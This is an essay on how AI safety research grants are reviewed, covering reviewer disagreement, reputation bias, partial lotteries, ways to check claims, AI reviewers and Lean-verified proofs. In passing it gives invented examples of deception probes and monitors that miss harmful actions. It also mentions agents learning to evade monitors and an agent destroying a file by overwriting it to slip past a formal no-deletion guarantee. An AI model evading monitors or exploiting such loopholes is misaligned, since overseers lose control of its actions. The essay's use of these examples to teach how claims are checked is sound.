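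The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and promised first-stage results only a week later. If the institute kept to that timetable, its staff assessed more than 100 applications a day, and the main parts of each could run to 1,200 words. For an earlier programme on the wider safety of AI in society, the institute had used more than 150 external reviewers to cut just over 300 applications to 82.

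Reviewers for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. Applicants had to meet all five criteria, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), but the institute published no points or weights. Shortlisted applicants worked with an expert to improve their proposals, and that expert had no vote on the outcome. The institute gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. Independent researchers could apply, usually by pairing with an organization that would manage the money.

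The programme is no longer open to new applicants. The UK AI Security Institute had announced another round for summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

### Credibility signals in the application

Funders who know the field still collect the usual credibility signals. The Alignment Project's application form asked for an ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn profile and for the team's five most relevant outputs (publications, patents, preprints or products). This request is sensible if the reviewer opens the outputs, but a reviewer with a hundred applications to get through in a day may only have time to count them.

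The Long-Term Future Fund published nine fictionalized examples of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. At least six mention the applicant's papers, several of them in "major" venues, and others mention how many members a group had gained. None mentions anyone checking a result. The summaries were for donors, so the managers may have known much more than they wrote. A reader commented that the fund had not said which of the nine it accepted, and without that, readers cannot tell which of these details affected the decisions.

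### The dispute over written criteria

In 2025 the head of an AI policy group that several of these funders had turned down argued on the EA Forum that the large private funders decide by informal judgment, without written scoring rubrics. Their rejection letters, the critic said, contained no scores or benchmarks. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had published criteria for AI governance grants, such as track record and cost-effectiveness. But it weighed them "holistically", and its letter to the critic addressed only some of them clearly.

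The critic had helped run competitions for US homelessness funding, in which reviewers awarded points for specific results and published the totals. Enrolling clients in health insurance, for example, earned up to three points. The critic would let grantmakers overrule such a score if they explained why in writing. This is meant to catch grantmakers who have started to favour projects merely because they feel familiar.

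The critique also argues that AI safety grantmakers cannot learn much from experience because nobody can observe whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is falling, whereas a malaria charity can track infection rates. The argument is more convincing for policy work, the critic's main subject, than for technical research. A funder can find out within a year or two whether a monitoring tool works or whether another team has reproduced a result, even if the work's effect on the overall risk stays unknown.

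Grantmakers gave the critic several reasons for working informally. One said the LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles, so it had no common criteria to write down. Another had wanted to estimate how much each grant reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think this was too difficult. A third feared that applicants would game any published target, for example by holding pointless meetings with officials if the funder counted meetings. The critic answered that a good rubric is hard to game, and gave the example of restaurant inspections, where a restaurant can't easily look clean without being clean.

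That answer restates Spence's cost condition, and it limits which criteria a research funder should use. The critic suggests counting outputs such as papers per dollar, but applicants can buy authorship from a paper mill. It would be much harder to buy points awarded for results that a reviewer has reproduced.

Muehlhauser describes the same funder differently, though he was not replying to the critique. He says its staff have spent more than ten years watching what grants achieved, often with access to confidential information, and that the main problem is having too few staff. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, he says, and if nobody suitable takes the job, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

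The writer Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, noted that SFF's recommenders investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. Muehlhauser replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, while Coefficient's new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and on finding founders. He also knew of private information that counted against some of SFF's grants.

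Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers, estimating that the field had one for every 28 people in it. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the number of people who could join the field with funding matters more. Another commenter asked why funders did not investigate less thoroughly. Julian Hazell of Coefficient replied in June 2026 with the subjective view that the field's funders were already investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier.

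Neither side offers a record of what grantmakers predicted and what then happened. A funder could create one by writing down the chance that each project it funds will reach a specific result by a set date. After a hundred grants, it could check whether its 70% predictions came true about 70% of the time, and whether its most experienced staff predicted better than the others.

### How far reviewers agree

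Medical research funders have used written criteria and numerical scores for decades, so their experience is a partial test of the critic's proposal. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reconstructed the review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which scores applications from 1 to 9. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications in panels. Reviewers of the same application agreed no more than they would by chance, either in their scores or in the strengths and weaknesses they described. Despite receiving the same instructions, they also differed in how they converted a given number of weaknesses into a score.

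A points rubric could make reviewers convert weaknesses into scores consistently, because it specifies how many points to deduct for each one. It would not by itself make two reviewers notice the same weakness.

The study probably understates how well reviewers can sort a normal pile of applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, some of them after revision, so the sample had no hopeless ones. Suppose, as an illustration, that applications vary in true quality as much as reviewers vary in judging them. The reliability of one reviewer's score is then

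variance in quality / (variance in quality + variance among reviewers) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

If quality follows a bell curve, its variance drops to about 0.22 among the best fifth of applications. Reliability then drops to 0.22/1.22, or 0.18, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Averaging three independent scores raises reliability to 0.75 for all applications but only to 0.40 for the best fifth. Three reviewers can therefore screen out weak applications well but still rank the strong ones poorly.

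Real panels show a similar pattern. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) used panel members' scores for 2,705 applications to Australia's main medical research funder to simulate how random variation in scoring would change the decisions. In the simulation, 61% of applications were never funded, 9% were always funded, and the result for the other 29% depended on chance. This uncertain group included 59% of the applications that had actually won money. The NeurIPS experiments also found that committees agreed more about which papers to reject than about which to accept.

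Reviewers could disagree and still choose well on average. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, after adjusting for the applicant's record and institution. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the best-scoring of those grants and found that scores within that group poorly predicted later output. Both studies cover only funded applications and measure results by publications and citations, so neither can show what the rejected applicants would have discovered.

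Some evidence suggests that training makes scores more consistent. In *Grant Peer Review* (2015), Sattler, McKnight and colleagues tested a short video that explained what each point on the NIH scale means. Professors who watched it scored more accurately and agreed more often than those who did not. But they scored short descriptions, which are much easier to judge than a full research plan.

These results support the critic's distrust of unaided judgment more than they support the proposed remedy. A grantmaker who investigates for longer will uncover more facts, but that does not correct for their individual tastes. Funders could easily improve the process by having two people score each serious application before either sees the other's opinion. The ARM Fund could do this by hiding the lead investigator's score until the others have entered theirs.

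### More applications and better prose

For *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected application numbers from 12 large research funders. Compared with 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, applications were up 17% by 2024 and 57% by 2025. That implies growth of about a third from 2024 to 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. If a funder makes the same number of awards, a 57% rise in applications reduces a 20% success rate to about 13%.

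RoRI's James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees of University College London think AI caused a significant part of the rise but say they cannot yet tell how much. Applications were already growing for other reasons. Applications to the UK's main public research funder rose by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, and that period began well before ChatGPT.

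The share of applications falling below the quality threshold also dropped, from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees calls this "quality compression": the worst proposals improve, the best do not, and reviewers find it harder to tell them apart. The ideas may be converging as well. *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), also in Times Higher Education, reports that a study of US federal grant proposals linked LLM use to less original ideas.

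Some funders try to exclude AI-generated text. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new safety organizations, automatically removes submissions that appear AI-generated. If its filter works like the detectors described earlier, it will also remove submissions from many applicants who used an LLM to polish their own writing. Rees and Wilsdon consider bans unenforceable. They want funders to give less weight to the proposal and more to the researcher's team, track record and current work, with AI tools helping to compile this information. They acknowledge that this could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

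Overloaded reviewers may move in that direction without any change of policy. As an invented example, suppose a funder receives 400 applications and has time to read 80 properly. Eighty of the applications come from well-known institutions, and 40% of those are substantive. The other 320 come from strangers, and 10% of those are substantive.

| | From known institutions | From strangers |
|---|---|---|
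| Applications | 80 | 320 |
| Substantive applications | 32 | 32 |
| Substantive applications found by reading 80 | 32 | 8 |

A reviewer who reads only applications from known institutions finds four times as much good work per hour, but misses half of all the good work and never finds out, because nobody reads the other applications. Reserving 20 of the 80 readings for randomly chosen applications from strangers would find about six fewer good applications on average. However, it would find two that the reviewer would otherwise have missed, and give the funder its own estimate of how often strangers' work is good.

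### How names change reviews

Affiliation can affect the verdict as well as the order of reading. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Reviewers saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

| Name shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
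|---|---|
| The Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| The early-career researcher | 65% |

All the reviewers had the same text, so the paper's quality cannot explain the difference. Reviewers judged the paper more harshly with an unknown name on it than with no name. The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so names would probably have less effect on a grantmaker choosing between a university lecturer and an independent researcher.

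*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes a trial at a computer science conference. Each of 500 ordinary submissions went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6 for papers from famous authors or top universities, and by about 2.1 for papers from top companies.

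Small advantages of this kind can grow. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career researchers in the Netherlands who scored just above the cut-off for a grant with others who scored just below it. Over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding, partly because the narrow losers applied for further grants less often.

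A previous grant therefore partly reflects luck, and a reviewer who treats it as independent proof of quality adds to the effect of that luck. In AI safety, one grant can also help an applicant get another. SFF's fast grants guarantee that an application is eligible for its main round, and the training organization BlueDot Impact introduces recipients of its seed grants to larger funders. A funder that narrowly rejects a newcomer could tell them the decision was close and invite them to reapply.

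### When reputation is informative

Reviewers who take names into account are not necessarily being unfair. A reputation takes years of work to build, and its owner can lose it quickly. Unlike the applicants in Spence's model, established researchers deal with the same funders again and again. Exaggerating a result pays only if

gain from exaggerating > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

Suppose exaggeration would win a $50,000 grant and the chance of exposure is 10%. A researcher who expects another $1 million in funding over a career risks losing an average of $100,000 of that by exaggerating, which is twice the value of the grant. A stranger with no other prospects in the field risks almost nothing. A funder therefore has a reason to trust the established researcher's unverified claims more, even if both are equally talented.

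The argument applies to claims that somebody might check. It offers little protection against sincere error, since researchers who believe a wrong result do not expect to be exposed. It also gives no reason to prefer a famous author when reviewers can read the author's complete argument, as Huber's reviewers could. People can also lose their reputations for reasons unrelated to their research. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements.

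Applicants whom a funder doesn't know can rely partly on someone else's reputation. A respected researcher who vouches for an applicant in public, as Manifund's regrantors often do, will lose some credibility if the work turns out to be bad. A reference like this is most informative when the referee has examined the work and rarely recommends anyone.

### Partial lotteries

If panels cannot rank the good applications reliably, a funder can draw lots among them. In a partial lottery, reviewers first reject the weak applications, may fund a few outstanding ones directly, and choose randomly from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one type of exploratory grant since 2013. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed its applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted the method for those grants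 and 25% did not. Only 40% favoured it for other kinds of grant.

A lottery might have helped in at least one AI safety funding competition. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a share of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them and the project funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed applicants got nothing. Choosing randomly among the 91 would have kept fame and personal connections from influencing the final choice, though they could still have influenced the endorsements.

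The case for a lottery is weaker when a funder expects a few grants to produce most of the benefit. If its grantmakers can recognize those few, a lottery would waste their most valuable knowledge. The Australian and NIH results suggest that reviewers often cannot, but those studies concern medical research, and nobody has run the same test on AI safety grants. Lotteries also reward people for entering many times. Now that an AI agent can write an application for almost nothing, a funder would have to limit each person to one entry and keep the first screening strict.

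A lottery would also produce some of the evidence missing from the dispute over criteria. Because winners would be chosen at random, they and the losers would be equally good on average. The funder could contact both groups two years later, have experts assess their work without knowing who had won, and estimate how much difference the money made. With only 33 winners, the estimate would be imprecise, but several funders could pool their results.

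## Checking the claims and the evidence

Reviewers who disagree about an application can often settle part of the disagreement by examining the work. The procedure below uses no credibility signals, so a reviewer could follow it without seeing the author's name or publication list. It starts with the quickest check to limit the time spent on weak submissions. The times are rough estimates for a reviewer with technical training and a paper of ordinary length.

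| Step | Time | Failures it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Find the central claim and what would refute it | 10–20 minutes | Claims too vague to test; abstracts that promise more than the results support |
| Check the references the claim depends on | 30–60 minutes | Invented sources; real sources that do not support the text |
| Look for the closest earlier work | 1–2 hours | Old ideas under new names |
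| Check baselines, sample sizes and held-out tests | 1–3 hours | Gains that come from chance, a weak comparison or tuning on the test data |
| Run the code | An hour to a day | Missing files; numbers the code does not produce |
| Reproduce one result | A day to several weeks | Coding errors; results that depend on choices the paper never mentions |

Reviewers rarely need to run the later checks on a submission that fails an early one. At 15 minutes per application, looking for a testable claim in 400 applications would take about 100 hours, while reproducing one result from each would take years.

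### The central claim

The reviewer first writes the main claim in one sentence, then describes a result that would disprove it. "Our method makes models more honest" is too vague to test until the paper specifies which models the claim covers, how it measures honesty and what it compares the method with. The reviewer can then check whether the results support the whole claim or only a narrower one. For example, an abstract may make a claim about "language models" when the experiment used a single small model.

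Writing the claim down also helps the reviewer decide which mistakes matter. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used LLMs to look for errors in published machine learning papers. It counted a mistake as substantive if it could change the results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader. This definition covers an invalid proof but not a wrong cross-reference.

### References and earlier work

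Ansorge notes that most citations go unchecked because journals often give reviewers ten days or two weeks to review a paper that may cite fifty or more works. Publishers' software mainly confirms that a cited work exists and has a valid DOI. This catches invented references but misses real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for, which Ansorge considers much more common.

A reviewer can open the references that the central claim depends on, plus a few others chosen at random. If 8 of a paper's 40 references are wrong, a random sample of 8 has about an 86% chance of including at least one of them.

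Searching for what a method does instead of what its author calls it helps reviewers find the closest earlier work, since a new name can hide an old idea. A commenter on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* found related work one of the most productive things to ask LLMs about, but LLMs are less reliable at judging novelty. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which ten systems detected copied or paraphrased claims more reliably than claims spread across several earlier papers. A paper that combines two known ideas could therefore pass as new. A repeat of earlier work can still be valuable if the author presents it as one.

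### Baselines, sample sizes and held-out tests

A baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat. If 95% of the answers in a test set are honest, a program that labels every answer honest is 95% accurate, so a deception detector with 96% accuracy has barely improved on it. The paper should also compare its method with the strongest alternative that is easy to run, such as asking another model to read the answers.

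Small samples can produce a gain by chance. Suppose a new detector catches 45 of 50 deceptive answers and the baseline catches 42 of another 50. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about

2 × √(0.90 × 0.10/50 + 0.84 × 0.16/50) = 0.13,

or 13 points in either direction. The new detector could be much better than the baseline or somewhat worse. If both detectors ran on the same answers, counting the ones that only one of them caught would give a sharper comparison.

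A held-out test uses data that played no part in developing the method. Authors can use test data in development without noticing, for example by training a detector on each layer of a model and reporting the layer that did best on the test. If 40 detectors guessed at random on 50 answers, half of them deceptive, the best one would typically get about 65% right. The paper should explain how the authors chose the final version and which data they used to choose it.

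### Safety scores that track general capability

An AI model can also do better on a safety test merely because it is more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of misrepresenting capability improvements as safety advances. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Using a statistical technique called principal component analysis, they combined these into one capabilities score that accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means an identical order, and 0% means no relationship.

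MT-Bench, a conversation test then used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7%. The figure for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, was 62.1%. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and in the study, anything under 40% counted as low. If both safety figures are based on all 26 models, the true correlation for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, so the evidence about MT-Bench is firmer.

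Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A high correlation means that a score may have improved without any safety research, but the property being measured can still be important, since people have good reason to want helpful models.

The models in the study are long out of date, so reviewers should not apply its percentages to current models. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues released MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy by testing whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest.

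Established laboratories can inflate claims in this way too, by advertising a larger model's higher alignment score as progress on safety. A reviewer can check for it by asking for general ability scores alongside the safety scores. As an invented example, suppose that among existing models, every 10 extra points of general ability go with 6 extra points on a safety test. A laboratory's new training method raises general ability by 10 points and safety by 8:

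gain beyond capability = 8 − (0.6 × 10) = 2 points.

The laboratory could truthfully announce an 8-point improvement in safety, although a generally better model would be expected to gain 6 of those points anyway. The reviewer would need to find out whether the other 2 are more than noise.

### Running the code and reproducing a result

Unfamiliar code can delete or leak files, so a reviewer should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the computer. Reproduction means getting the same result from the same data and analysis, while replication means testing the same question with new data.

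Published papers often fail even the easier of these tests. SCORE, a project with 865 researchers, found that data were available for only 24% of 600 social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018 (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes an audit of 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. In machine learning, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that an effort published in 2019 reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

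| Papers | Starting material | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Social science (SCORE) | Original data and code | 91% approximately, 77% precisely |
| Social science (SCORE) | Data rebuilt from public sources | 38% approximately, 11% precisely |
| *Psychological Science* | Final dataset | 58% fully |
| *Psychological Science* | Raw data | 28% fully |
| Machine learning | The paper without the authors' code | 64% |

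The steps between raw and final data may be a good place for reviewers to look. Brodeur and colleagues found that teams often had more trouble reconstructing how the original researchers cleaned the data and decided what to exclude than running the final analysis. A reviewer of an AI experiment would face the same problem if given a spreadsheet of scores without the model's answers or the rule for discarding failed runs.

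AI agents may make reproduction cheap enough for ordinary grant review. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers chose the cheapest experiment that still supported the main claim, and fixed the number to reproduce before any agent started. Each experiment needed at most an estimated 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which would cost $192 at the study's price of $2 an hour. A human reviewer can also save time by choosing an experiment this way.

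With the released code, data and trained models, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate fell to 27% without the trained model and 15% without the code. Three of the four agents used open-weight models, and none used the strongest models available. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so an agent that kept trying for longer would probably do better.

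A failed attempt by such an agent is weak evidence against a paper. The best agent failed on 59% of the papers with complete materials. If all those papers were sound, then even an agent that failed on every unsound paper would be only 1.7 times (1/0.59) as likely to fail on an unsound paper as on a sound one. A success is much more informative, provided that somebody checks the logs to confirm that the agent produced the expected number rather than copying it from the paper.

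Success rates in other fields depend heavily on what counts as success. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), more than 40% of the social science estimates produced by the strongest models exactly matched the originals, although the models hadn't seen the original code. An agent in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026) came within 5% of the published value for 76% of 571 numerical claims in computational physics. A reviewer using an agent should therefore decide in advance how close a result has to be to the published one to count as a successful reproduction.

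### Predicting which results will hold up

Some experiments are too expensive to repeat, so reviewers must use their judgment. In SCORE, 49% of 164 papers replicated in new data, and forecasters predicted the outcomes correctly 76% of the time with one method and 78% with another. If forecasters are right 77% of the time about both sound and unsound results, a favourable forecast has a likelihood ratio of 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. It would raise a 50% chance that a result is sound to 77%, but a 5% chance to only 15%. Experts may do better with unsolicited submissions, since many are probably easier to dismiss than a published paper.

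Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) got weaker results in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. Prices in a market where people bet on the replications had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. The researchers concluded that running a replication is much more informative than predicting one.

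Automated forecasts of whether claims will replicate are less consistent. Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports on a public competition in which no team beat an uninformative baseline in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. In the third round, the replication rate was 61% for the claims teams rated highest and 29% for those they rated lowest. Such forecasts can help reviewers choose which claims to check first, but they aren't reliable enough to base funding decisions on.

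A single replication may not settle the matter either. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. Effects in SCORE's replications were also smaller than in the original studies, with correlations of 0.10 instead of 0.25. Detecting the smaller effect takes about six times as many participants ((0.25/0.10)² ≈ 6), so a replication no larger than the original can easily miss a real effect.

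### AI systems as reviewers

AI can also speed up the earlier steps by searching a paper for errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, ranging from typos and swapped digits to citations that reversed a source's conclusion. They tested twelve AI reviewers, including one they had built. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers, and a different one found 81% in machine learning papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered papers.

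The choice of model made the largest difference, but instructions mattered too. The table shows the share of planted errors found in the astrophysics papers with a one-sentence request for a referee report and with a long set of instructions on what to check.

| Model | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% |

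Misdescribed sources were especially hard to find. In astrophysics, the team's own system, which had to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, the leading systems caught 53% to 60%, perhaps because the models contain more information about that literature. Even when an AI report finds no errors in the references, a reviewer should still open the most important ones.

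Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. LLMs judged whether each review had caught the planted errors, and the benchmark did not cover novelty or significance. An imperfect AI reviewer can still help, because human experts also miss major errors and recommend acceptance anyway, according to *FLAWS* (2025).

An AI's overall verdict on a paper deserves less trust than a specific error it points out, because the reviewer can check the error directly but has no comparable way to check the verdict. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study in which LLM reviewers gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. In another study, automated review accepted 10 of 45 AI-written manuscripts, and human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten.

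Confidentiality also limits the use of these tools. Most major publishers discourage or prohibit reviewers from putting manuscripts into public AI tools, according to Ansorge. Unlike a preprint, an unpublished grant application is confidential, so a funder should tell applicants which tools its reviewers will use.

### Three kinds of safety work

The same procedure works differently for an experiment, a theoretical argument and a proposed framework. All the claims in this table are invented.

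| Kind of work | Failing claim | Passing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on models | "Our probe detects deception in language models with 96% accuracy." | "On held-out answers from two new models, our probe catches 71% of 500 deceptive answers. A model reading the same answers catches 58%, with the same 1% rate of false alarms." |
| Theoretical argument | "Ten monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will almost never all miss the same one." | "Ten monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will all miss the same one at most 10% of the time, however similar they are." |
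| Proposed framework | "Our five-layer architecture keeps AI aligned at every level of capability." | "In this test environment, requiring a second agent to approve file changes halves destructive actions, and the agents still finish 90% of their tasks." |

**Experiments.** A probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The reviewer finds that 95% of the answers in the failing paper's test set are honest and that the whole set comes from one model, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe "detects deception" or that it works on "language models" in general. This check takes less than an hour and requires no code. The passing paper compares its probe with a strong baseline, and the probe's 13-point advantage is well outside the margin of error of about 6 points. The reviewer can spend an hour recalculating the 71% from the released answers, then a day or two trying the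 probe on another model. The claim would fail if a simple baseline did as well as the probe on that model.

**Theoretical arguments.** The failing proof multiplies the ten miss rates and gets 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. This is valid only if the monitors miss actions independently. If all ten are copies of one model, they may miss exactly the same actions, which would make the combined miss rate 10%. The passing claim avoids this assumption, because the ten monitors cannot all miss an action more often than any one of them does. Instead of running code, the reviewer can test a proof by hand on extreme cases, in this case two identical monitors. This often exposes an unstated assumption and takes a few minutes, while checking every step of a long proof could take weeks.

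**Frameworks.** The failing proposal does not explain what each layer does or how anyone would notice that the system was misaligned, so no result could count against it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* advises authors to ask what their theory predicts that other theories do not. For the passing claim, the obvious alternative is a fixed rule that blocks risky file changes without a second agent. The reviewer can run the test environment with the second agent, with the rule instead, and with neither. If the rule works equally well, the architecture adds nothing in that setting. A framework without a prototype can still be a reasonable research proposal if its author presents it as one and specifies such a comparison.

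### A proof that needed no credentials

Checking can be so easy and reliable that the author's reputation no longer matters. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer verifies every step of a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. At 17 million lines, it was far too long for anyone to read, but the Lean community certified it as correct a day later in a blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

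The certification rested on four findings:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Lean's standard library, and experts had examined it beforehand.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the library's statement, according to two independent tools.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

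None of these findings depends on who Alpöge is or where he works. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the files and commands anyone needs to repeat the checks. The fastest check takes under four minutes on a powerful computer with about 50 GB of memory. In Spence's terms, this is a signal that a weak candidate could not realistically obtain but a reviewer can verify with very little effort.

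An unknown author might still need access to a more powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. A funder could offer the same help to an applicant with a large proof.

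The post also explains why a reviewer should not treat the presence of Lean code as a guarantee, even from a leading laboratory. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

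The programs that check proofs can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how AI models found a series of bugs in Lean's core and other checkers in 2026. In response, Breitner built a checker with a mathematical proof of its own reliability, and this checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

A certified proof can also be hard to understand. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* provides a 265-page working guide, dated two days after the release, that still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove outright. The theorem is true whether or not anyone can explain it, but a funder deciding whether to support an author's next project may also want to question the author.

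### Why most safety claims have no such checker

Lean, a proof assistant, can verify that a conclusion follows from definitions and assumptions, but most AI safety claims are about how a trained model will behave with real users, in situations nobody can list in advance. Whether the claim "This monitor catches deceptive agents" is true depends on what counts as deception, which agents the monitor watches and whether they learn to evade it. The evidence is therefore usually a sample of behaviour, and another sample could turn out differently.

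Even in mathematics, a person has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that a person has to read only about twenty lines to know what the five theorems in the Riemann proof state. But the definitions behind a recent computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

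A safety proof needs definitions of the AI system, its surroundings and the harm to be prevented. The author may have written these definitions only recently, whereas mathematicians have long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means, even though no one has proved it.

Suppose an author proves in Lean that an AI agent can never delete a customer's files without approval, but the proof defines deletion as using the operating system's delete command. Lean would accept the proof, even though a real agent could still destroy a file without approval by overwriting it with blank text. A reviewer could find the gap by reading the definition of deletion and asking a security engineer how else a file might be lost, or by letting the real agent try to destroy a test file.

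## Testing the author's understanding and staging the money

Even if a tool passes every check on its code and data, a funder may still be unsure about its author, because a grant pays for future work. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faces a similar problem. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the area. The organizers expect that such authors could not explain what to work on next, and that next work is what a grant would pay for.

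A funder can judge the person through a technical conversation, a short work sample, references from people who have used the work, or a small first grant. Employers have long used similar tools, and psychologists have measured how well some of them predict performance.

### What hiring research has found

The validity of a selection method is the correlation between candidates' scores and how well they do the job. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare their 2022 estimates with a widely cited set from 1998. The last column of the table shows the chance that the higher-scoring of two random candidates is also the better performer, calculated from each newer estimate *r* as 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. This calculation assumes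 that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Validity exceeded in about 90% of settings | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
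| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions, and the interviewer scores the answers against a scale written beforehand. A grantmaker's friendly chat with an applicant is an unstructured interview. Writing down five questions and a scoring scale takes an hour and might double the interview's validity.

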